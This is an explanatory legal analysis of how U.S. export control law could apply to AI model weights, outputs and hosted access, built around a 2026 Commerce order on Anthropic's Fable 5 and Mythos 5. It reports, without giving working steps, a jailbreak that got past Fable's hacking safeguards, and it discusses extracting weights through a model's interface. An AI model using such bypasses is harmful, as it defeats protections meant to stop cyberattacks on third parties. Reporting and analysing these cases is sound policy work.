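# How U.S. export control law could apply to AI models: weights, outputs, support by U.S. persons, and the model as a whole

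## How export control law works, and the 2026 order that tested it on an AI model

United States export control law governs what people and companies may send out of the country, to whom, and for what use. The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury Department runs economic sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods, software and information that also have military or intelligence uses. Congress and the executive branch have struggled for decades to balance security against the competitiveness of American exporters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

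If any branch of U.S. export control law covers AI models, it is the one run by the Commerce Department. It rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). This body of law developed around things that pass from one party to another, such as a machine in a crate, a program on a disk, or drawings attached to an email. A commercial AI model usually stays on the company's servers, which compute replies to the requests customers type. In 2026, Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, Hoefer (2026) asked "What exactly is the export?" in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

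### Items, exports and licenses

A lawyer handling an export control question asks whether there is an item that the EAR cover, whether someone has exported it, and whether that export needs a license, given the recipient and the use. If any answer is no, the EAR normally don't require a license. The main exception concerns U.S. persons (citizens, permanent residents, U.S. companies and anyone located in the United States), who need a license for some kinds of help to weapons programs and foreign military intelligence even when they transfer no item.

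Export control law divides items into commodities, software and technology. A precision milling machine is a commodity, the program that steers its cutting head is software, and the drawings and tolerances from which another factory could build the machine are technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), ECRA's definition covers information, tangible or not, that is "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else.

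The EAR cover nearly everything of these three kinds that is in the United States or comes from it, even pencils, but they control some items more strictly than others. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and each entry has a code, the export control classification number (ECCN). ECCN 2B001, for instance, covers certain machine tools. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on the reasons for control in its entry and on the country of destination. An unlisted item can go to most of the world without a license, but it remains subject to the EAR, so BIS can still restrict it in other ways.

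In January 2025, the Biden administration created a separate export control entry for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and BIS removed it in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule requires licenses for advanced computing hardware in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

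BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines "export" to include any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", so emailing a file to Toronto counts. The definition also covers giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a "deemed export", and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, and any entity not organized under U.S. law. For example, if an engineer from India on a work visa studies controlled drawings in a California office, the employer has exported them to India. If the engineer had already become a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada.

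Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code. Source code is the text that programmers write and read. Object code is the version that the computer runs, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "inscrutable". Giving a foreign colleague in California the object code of a controlled program is therefore not a deemed export, but showing that colleague the source code might require a license. Sending the same object code abroad is still an ordinary export, since software is an item in either form.

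Contact with an item usually becomes a deemed export through a release. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone conveys either of them in speech or writing. If a visitor walks past a machine and learns nothing controlled from it, there is no release. Under the same section, a person who uses a password or other "access information" to cause a release needs the same authorization that an exporter would need. BIS wrote the core of both definitions in 2016, before anyone sold access to a large language model.

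Whether an exporter needs a license usually depends on the list and the destination, but catch-all controls are based on the use or the user. For example, an exporter who knows that an item is going to a missile program or a Chinese military-intelligence agency may need a license even if the item isn't on any list.

BIS can also supply the knowledge itself by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that specified transactions now need a license. The letter takes effect without public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

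Technology and software are generally not subject to the EAR once they are "published", which roughly means that the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Harvard Law Review finds it plausible that Anthropic could rely on this exclusion, though the company had offered the public only the use of a model and kept the weights on its servers.

### The order of June 2 and the letter of June 12

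Anthropic first showed a Mythos model in April 2026. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks, so the company restricted it to selected organizations under a program called Glasswing. Access began with 12 launch partners, expanded to about 40 more U.S. companies, and then to a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that the administration approved. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how trust declined after that. Anthropic reportedly added about 50 organizations to the approved list, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. In a separate dispute already under way, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

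President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials on selecting those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

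That clause does not grant a new licensing power, but it does not remove any existing one either, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore act under ECRA ten days later without violating the order's text, even if the two actions fit together badly as policy. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, interprets the sequence as the voluntary approach "failing on its own terms".

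Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of Glasswing partners doing defensive security work.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon. They also cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had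 been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so the jailbreak may have tipped a decision that was already close.

On Friday, June 12, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduced this wording from Bloomberg. Lutnick cited ECRA and an EAR provision on military intelligence as authority, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

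Because the order covered foreign persons as well as foreign destinations, Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. A foreign student in Boston was also covered, and so were some of Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

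Talks began that weekend and reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. A customer sued on June 23.

Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, in a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to more than 100 U.S. institutions on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For two weeks, the order had therefore denied some of the people who might have repaired the safeguards access to the model.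 Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

A third letter, on June 30, lifted the license requirement for both models. Its stated basis was a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, along with several promises by Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the company promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving these two. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic did not keep its promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

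The episode changed how companies could read the June 2 order. At a House hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer can still decline the voluntary review, but it now has to consider the risk of receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

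### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still an adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had shown how to bypass the guardrails that separated the consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or take the model down, and Amodei refused. Officials then imposed the control "reluctantly," by Sacks's account, and wanted to lift it once the company had fixed the flaw. He considered a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition, and he denied any link to the earlier disputes.

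Other officials gave reasons that don't quite match. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, one said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Patching Fable would not have addressed that concern. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to the Reuters report in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor, citing a single source, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Kessler told the House in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

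The reasons could be connected. If the guardrails fail, anyone with a Fable account has something closer to Mythos, and a foreign intelligence service can open an account like anyone else. But Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings, so outsiders could not tell how much weight each reason carried.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak from the first evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The results Anthropic had seen were a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It had found no "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once, and it doubted that any company could make a model wholly resistant to narrow ones. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to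 justify a recall, new releases would halt across the industry.

By June 30 Anthropic had test results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said that its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests to leave a margin for error, and that the Amazon technique had bypassed them only within that margin, without reaching Fable's dangerous abilities. The company still trained a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more ordinary coding work.

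Anthropic's account of the negotiations also differs. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable as a threat. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test the model before release and had approved its deployment. A spokesperson said the White House had not raised the suspected Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

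Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a large financial stake in the result. But it named the models and tasks, which gives others something to check, and the government offered nothing as specific in public. Anthropic therefore has the better-documented case, but only about what the Amazon technique produced. The government could still have had reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so both sides agree on the capability the guardrails were restricting.

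The dispute is partly about which of two tests to apply. Under what Hoefer calls an incremental-risk approach, the test is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with other models is an argument of this kind. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, whatever else is on the market, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The capability-based approach is easier to administer, and it would also cover nearly every frontier model.

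### Four theories and four cases

Anthropic complied as though every session with a foreign user were an export. Whether the law requires that depends on what the controlled thing is. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous content that the model produces, and on any access to the running model. A further possibility starts from what a U.S. company does for its customer. Each has become a legal theory:

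- On the weights theory, the controlled item is the file of model weights, and an export takes place when that file goes abroad or someone releases its contents to a foreign person.
- On the output theory, particular answers are controlled technology, and the provider exports them when a foreign person receives them.
- On the support theory, serving a model to a forbidden end user is an activity of a U.S. person that needs a license, whether or not anyone exports an item.
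- On the whole-model theory, the model itself is a controlled item, and giving a foreign person access to it is an export.

The June 12 letter, as Anthropic read it, barred all of the following uses alike. The theories sort them differently.

In **Case A**, an engineer who is a foreign citizen without permanent residency works at the laboratory's California office and can open the files that hold the weights. Nothing leaves the building, so any export would have to be a deemed export.

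**Case B: the subscriber.** A shop owner in Canada, a U.S. ally, pays for a monthly plan and asks the model to fix a website's layout. The weights stay in the United States, and the reply contains nothing sensitive.

**Case C: the design.** A user abroad asks an AI model about a machine tool on the control list, and the model replies with unpublished design information detailed enough to help build one. An export lawyer would recognize the problem if an engineer at an American manufacturer had emailed the same information, but the AI model's provider may not know that the exchange took place.

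**Case D: the reseller.** A Chinese military-intelligence body uses the model through a third-country company that buys access in bulk and resells it. The provider sees only the reseller's account. Some of the requests may concern hacking tools, and others may be routine translation.

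## The theory that model weights are the controlled item

The weights theory requires the least extension of existing law because weights are stored in an ordinary file, the one the engineer in Case A can open. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers, and a much shorter program that combines them with whatever a user types. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run the model, and the company that trained it can't switch that copy off. An employee can copy the weights file to a drive or send it to a server in another country, as engineers have long done with drawings and programs. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law for this reason.

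The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the theory in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, explains why it singled out the weights. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or a competent team can work them out, but they produce meaningless output without trained weights. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, and BIS already restricted those chips. A government that could get neither the chips nor the weights would have no obvious way to get a frontier model of its own.

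Another of the rule's reasons, which bears on the later dispute over Fable 5, is that someone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards that make it refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks. When a user gets past the safeguards of a hosted model, the company can change its filters, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it has no control over a copy on someone else's computers. BIS thought a single leak so serious, and further copying so hard to prevent, that it wanted to examine the recipient's security before any weights were transferred.

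### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, applied to the "parameters" of a model whose training took at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS defined parameters as any value learned in training. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total, but collecting and curating the data did not.

BIS used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for a model's ability. For a given architecture, more computation generally produces a better model. Developers also budget computation before training starts, so they know early whether a model will exceed a threshold. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. It expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities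 significantly easier. BIS also said it would consider better measures of ability as they became available.

A company needed a license to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any country. BIS would presume that it should deny the license if the recipient was headquartered outside a list of favored countries. The list included the United States and 18 others: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten countries in continental Europe, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. Poland, Israel and India were not on the list.

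Companies headquartered in a favored country could receive weights under a license exception, which lets an exporter ship without applying for a license. They could store the weights almost anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, if the site met certain security conditions. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, required the weights to be stored on devices that held no other organization's data. It also required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response, and it prohibited windows in the areas with the servers. These conditions applied only to exported weights, not to weights that stayed in the United States.

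One of the conditions addressed a weakness in the idea that weights are a self-contained file, which is that an attacker may be able to reconstruct them bit by bit through the model's own interface. If someone could extract the weights this way in six months or less, the operator had to narrow the interface and secure it against such attacks. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a two-terabyte file the condition would apply to any interface that could send out more than about 127 kilobytes a second. A chat service with thousands of simultaneous users easily exceeds that rate. BIS still allowed the service to operate and treated extraction as a security problem.

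### Weaker closed models, fine-tuned models and foreign models

Published weights were not controlled, as is generally the case for published technology. If the best open model was stronger than a company's closed one, nobody would bother to steal the closed one, and a license requirement would burden its developer without any benefit. Note 2 of the entry therefore exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. The threshold was in effect 10²⁶ operations or that number, whichever was larger. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

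The exemption sets its threshold at the number of operations needed to match the ability of the best open model, but the developer then compares only the operations used to train its own model with that threshold. If matching the best open model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would escape the control, even if better methods had made it more capable than the open one. A regulator could answer that the number "needed" should fall as methods improve, but then the threshold would depend on trade secrets that only the leading companies know.

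Fine-tuned open models needed a separate exemption because later training counted toward the total. A company that downloads published weights and trains them further on its own data ends up with new, unpublished weights, and it could cross 10²⁶ operations with very little added training. Note 1 exempted these models as long as the added training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the number in Note 2, whichever was higher.

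For example, if the best open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that is the Note 2 number, a quarter of it is 2.25 × 10²⁵. This is the allowance because it is slightly above the fixed figure.

| Operations the company adds | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Below 10²⁶, so no control |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ but within the allowance, so exempt |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ and beyond the allowance, so ECCN 4E091 applies |

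In the last row, the company could still avoid control by publishing its weights. Once the best open model passed 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the percentage would always set the allowance, so the allowance for people who build on open models would have grown with those models.

BIS also used a foreign direct product rule to claim authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad. Such rules extend the EAR to items made in other countries with American technology. The version for weights treated a data center like a factory. If the data center's advanced chips or servers were subject to the EAR, so were any weights above the threshold produced there, wherever they were sent next.

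Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates trained a closed model above the threshold there, on advanced chips that a Taiwanese factory had made with American software. The use of that software would make the chips subject to the EAR, and training on those chips would make the weights subject to the EAR too. The company could use the license exception to send the model to a Japanese firm with a secure enough site. To send it to a Brazilian firm, the company would need a U.S. license and should expect a refusal. The model would remain controlled even if the company trained it further on uncontrolled chips.

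BIS also warned cloud companies inside the United States about training a model above the threshold for the American subsidiary of a company headquartered outside the favored countries. Giving the weights to the subsidiary does not itself send them across a border, but BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would pass them to its parent. The cloud company might then have aided a violation, so BIS told such providers to ask about the customer's plans first.

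All of these provisions apply to copies of the weights. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, because BIS wanted foreign customers to keep the benefits of the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places. Foreign data centers with special authorization could also sell this access, and BIS said it would forbid such sales only if it put equivalent limits on computing in the United States.

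### Technology, source code or object code

In an ECCN, the letter "D" means software and "E" means technology, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified weights as technology when it listed them under 4E091. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS describes AI models as "software programs". The two descriptions are compatible if the program is software and the weights are information it needs in order to work. But a lawyer could also see the weights as part of the program, and the choice between these readings has large consequences for Case A.

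Whether weights are classified as technology or software hardly matters when someone sends them abroad, since both are items. The classification does matter when a foreign engineer opens the file in California, because the deemed export rule does not cover software in object code form.

The argument for classifying weights as technology is that the statutory definition includes information necessary for the use of something else, and nobody can use the model's program properly without the weights. But people can usually learn something by reading the technology in older export cases, such as a drawing or a manual. An engineer who scrolls through billions of weights learns almost nothing from them, and under the EAR a release by inspection happens only when the inspection "reveals" technology or source code. A defense lawyer would argue that the engineer's inspection of the file revealed nothing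 and so was not a release.

That argument favors treating weights as object code, which computers run and people can't usefully read. But weights only partly resemble object code, which is a list of instructions normally translated from text a programmer wrote. Weights are numbers that a separate program multiplies and adds, and they aren't translated from anything a person wrote. Source code is also an awkward label because nobody writes or reads weights line by line, though developers do alter a model by changing its weights directly, much as they alter a program by changing its source.

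None of the three labels fits perfectly, but BIS's choice is defensible, mainly because the other two require text written by a programmer, and no such text exists for model weights. The choice also serves the purpose of the control, because an engineer who can open the file can usually copy it, and a copy is valuable to a foreign government even if the engineer doesn't understand the numbers in it.

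BIS understood what its choice meant for laboratories, because it wrote an exemption. The license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or another favored country. If weights had been object code, there would have been no deemed exports to exempt. The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered, not on the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could work with the weights without this license, but a visiting researcher might not have qualified.

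Rozenshtein warned in June 2026 that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and would over time make foreign talent much harder to recruit. Both risks are real, but they depend on how BIS drafts the control. The formal rule of 2025 did not shut out permanent staff, whereas the letter of June 12, 2026 shut out Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks.

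### Announced repeal, actual repeal

The diffusion rule added ECCN 4E091 to the regulations on January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the Trump administration's Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release and said that officials had instructions not to enforce it. The web version of the release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF version dated a day earlier said that it had "initiated" one.

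An agency can decide not to enforce a regulation, but it can remove one only by issuing another regulation, and Commerce did not do that for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to send it to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it could take effect.

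GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) treats the two parts of the announcement separately. The repeal was only planned, so Congress had nothing to review yet. The decision not to enforce was already final, and it applied to every company that the diffusion rule covered. Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that Commerce had suspended the licensing duties for all those companies and expected a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that the announcement was therefore a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

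The decision did not order Commerce to start enforcing the diffusion framework. Commerce and GAO largely agreed on the status of 4E091. Commerce told GAO that the framework remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rulemaking was complete, and GAO wrote that it remained legally in effect. A company that exported covered weights without a license in early 2026 would have violated the regulation, even though the government had publicly promised not to enforce it.

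When Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on June 12, the government still had an entry for model weights on its control list but was not enforcing it. Several commentators on the Anthropic order a month later thought that the rule was already gone. Rozenshtein, for example, wrote that Trump "immediately rescinded" it on returning to office. Lutnick did not rely on the entry, at least among the authorities that Reuters and others reported. It would not have helped him much, because it allowed hosted access and access by permanent foreign staff, and his letter stopped both.

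The repeal took effect on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips. In it, BIS said that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and that the agency was formalizing the rescission announced in May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule removed ECCN 4E091 and kept a few of the diffusion rule's other provisions, including a license exception for chip manufacturing. The special reach over foreign-made weights depended on 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

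### What the repealed entry is still worth

No company has to comply with 4E091 today, but a lawyer can still cite it as evidence of how BIS interprets ECRA. BIS concluded in a published rule that weights can be an item, that they are technology, and that ECRA allows it to put them on its list of controlled items. When BIS dropped the control, it objected to the policy but did not say that it had lacked the authority. It could list weights again through another interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented.

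The entry is also thin evidence because BIS never enforced it, so no exporter had a reason to contest the classification and no judge ruled on it. The hardest question, whether showing someone unreadable numbers "reveals" technology, never came up in a real case. Anyone who cites the entry to show that weights are an item also has to accept the rest of the rule, including the choice not to control hosted access. In a dispute like Anthropic's, the other side can point to that choice.

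BIS created a new entry for weights in 2025, presumably because it thought no existing entry covered them. Now that the entry is gone, closed weights are most naturally treated as an unlisted item. Such an item can be exported to most of the world without a license, though the catch-all controls or a letter from BIS can still require one.

### The threshold after two years

If BIS wanted to restore the control, it would have to check whether a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations still separated the models it worried about from the rest. The threshold was only a proxy for ability, and as training methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model could then be as dangerous as the ones BIS had in mind in 2025 and still fall below the threshold.

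The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) anticipated this problem, at least in part. In explaining why closed models were ahead of open ones, it noted that private algorithmic advances let developers get more ability from the same computation, but it still kept a fixed number for the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years later, well under the threshold. A stronger open model could raise the threshold automatically through Note 2, but BIS would have had to amend the entry to lower it.

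BIS also let developers classify their own models. In practice, the government would have had to rely on each developer's own count or use its power to demand the records.

These problems are objections to the threshold, not to the weights theory. BIS could instead list weights by what the model can do, perhaps using the tests of hacking ability that the June 2 executive order called for. The drawback is that, although a developer can calculate the amount of computation before training begins, it finds out what the model can do only after training, when copies of the weights may already be in a data center abroad.

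### The four cases under this theory

Under this theory, **Case A**, the foreign engineer at the California office, involves a deemed export if weights are technology and the engineer opens the file. Permission to open the file is probably not a deemed export until something passes to the engineer. Even a deemed export may not require a license. Under 4E091, the laboratory would not have needed one for a permanent employee. Since the repeal, it needs one only if a catch-all control or a letter from BIS requires it. If weights are object code, Case A involves no export.

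The Canadian shop owner in **Case B** receives a repaired web page and no weights, so there is no export of the controlled item. But if the provider kept a copy of the model in Toronto to give Canadian customers faster replies, it would have exported the weights to Canada when it put the copy there. That would be a single export to a data center, regardless of the shop owner's nationality or how many people later used the service.

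The theory also does not cover **Case C**, the machine-tool design, because the reply does not contain the model's weights. The reply may still contain information that an engineer could not lawfully email abroad, but an objection to that export has to be based on the reply itself.

The theory's result in **Case D** is the hardest to accept. Under the theory, a Chinese military-intelligence body can use the model every day through a reseller, and nobody has exported the weights as long as they stay on the provider's servers. The provider would need a license to knowingly send that body the weights, even though the control list currently has no entry for them, because the catch-all control on military-intelligence users also covers unlisted items.

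## The theory that particular outputs are controlled technology

Under the output theory, the AI company in Case C has exported technology, just as a manufacturer would have if one of its engineers had emailed the same machine-tool design abroad.

The argument for this view is that the EAR classify information by its content, not its author. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* lists forms that technology can take, such as written and spoken communications, drawings, formulas, tables and design files, and sets no condition on who or what produced them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* applies this to AI, on the grounds that a missile guidance schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document.

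The theory also avoids a dispute that any control on the model itself has to face, over whether a foreigner who chats with a model has received the model. The foreigner has certainly received the answer, as Harvard Law Review accepts.

### "Necessary" and "required"

Rozenshtein quotes the legal test as "information necessary" for the development or use of an item, and thinks this arguably covers a model's answers. Export lawyers who classify drawings more often ask whether the information is "required". The regulations use both "necessary" and "required", but at different steps of the analysis.

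The word "necessary" comes from the definition of technology, which covers information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The item can be unlisted, so unpublished instructions for repairing an office chair are technology. Technology is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for published information. Like other items, it usually needs a license only if an entry on the control list covers it.

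Whether a list entry covers a piece of technology usually depends on whether the technology is "required." According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the list controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The term covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list.

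BIS gives an example of a product that it controls only at 400 megahertz or above. Production methods A, B and C let a manufacturer reach only 399 megahertz, but adding methods D and E brings the product to 400. All five methods are "necessary" in the ordinary sense, because nobody could make the controlled product without them, but only D and E are "required" technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised the definitions of "necessary" and "required" in a single rule, so the difference is presumably deliberate.

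Rozenshtein's phrase therefore shows that an answer can be subject to the EAR, but not that anyone needs a license to send it. To require a license, the government normally has to name a listed item and show that the answer contains the part of the technology that matters for the item's listed features. A dangerous answer can fail this test. Persuasive propaganda, for instance, isn't technology, because it doesn't help anyone develop, make or use an item.

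### An answer about a machine tool

In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, ECCN 2B001 covers sufficiently precise lathes with at least two axes that can move in coordination. Precision is measured by "unidirectional positioning repeatability", or roughly how closely the machine returns to the same position when it approaches from the same direction. An axis that travels less than a meter meets the threshold at 0.9 micrometers or better. Separate entries cover technology for the lathes' development (2E001), production (2E002) and use (2E201).

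If a user in a country to which the export would need a license asks a model about lathe design, a general account of how computers steer cutting tools isn't "required" for the listed lathes, because it helps with every computer-controlled lathe. Neither is a design that gets the machine to 3 micrometers. But if the model supplies an unpublished method that improves a short axis from 1.2 micrometers to 0.8, that method takes the lathe across the threshold, like D and E in BIS's example. The method remains controlled even if it would also work for a machine that BIS controls less strictly. Asking for it in pieces over several chats probably wouldn't help the user or the company avoid the control, because D and E are both "required" even though the manufacturer needs all five methods.

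2E201, the entry for "use" technology, is harder to meet. It applies "according to the General Technology Note", as quoted in the unofficial copy *Classification Details*, so the technology must also be "required". BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing, which exporters commonly read as all six together. On that reading, a tip on how to run the machine would fall outside 2E201.

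Even an expert might struggle to classify the 0.8-micrometer answer. Under the list, a lathe model's stated repeatability comes from tests on five machines, but nobody has built the lathe described in the chat. The list also excludes machines limited to certain products, including crankshafts and dental prostheses, so the same design advice could be inside or outside 2B001 depending on what the user wants to make with the lathe.

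It is also unclear whether a design that doesn't work is controlled. This question seldom arises with a drawing from a working factory, but AI models sometimes give plausible designs that fail. A method that never reaches 0.9 micrometers can hardly be "responsible for achieving" it. However, BIS defines "development" to include design concepts and prototypes, so a flawed design that saves an engineer months of work could still count.

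### An answer about a software flaw

The June 2026 dispute was about hacking, which has its own entries on the list. These entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on dual-use exports. Their central term is "intrusion software", meaning software specially designed or modified to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to take or change data or make the device run outside instructions. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, often fits this definition.

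But BIS does not list exploits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the entries cover the tools for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software, and information for developing it, while leaving out the intrusion software itself. This holds even when an exploit also delivers or controls other exploits. Applied to a model's answers, the guidance gives an odd result:

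| What the model returns | Status under the cyber entries |
|---|---|
| The location of a flaw in a program | Not listed |
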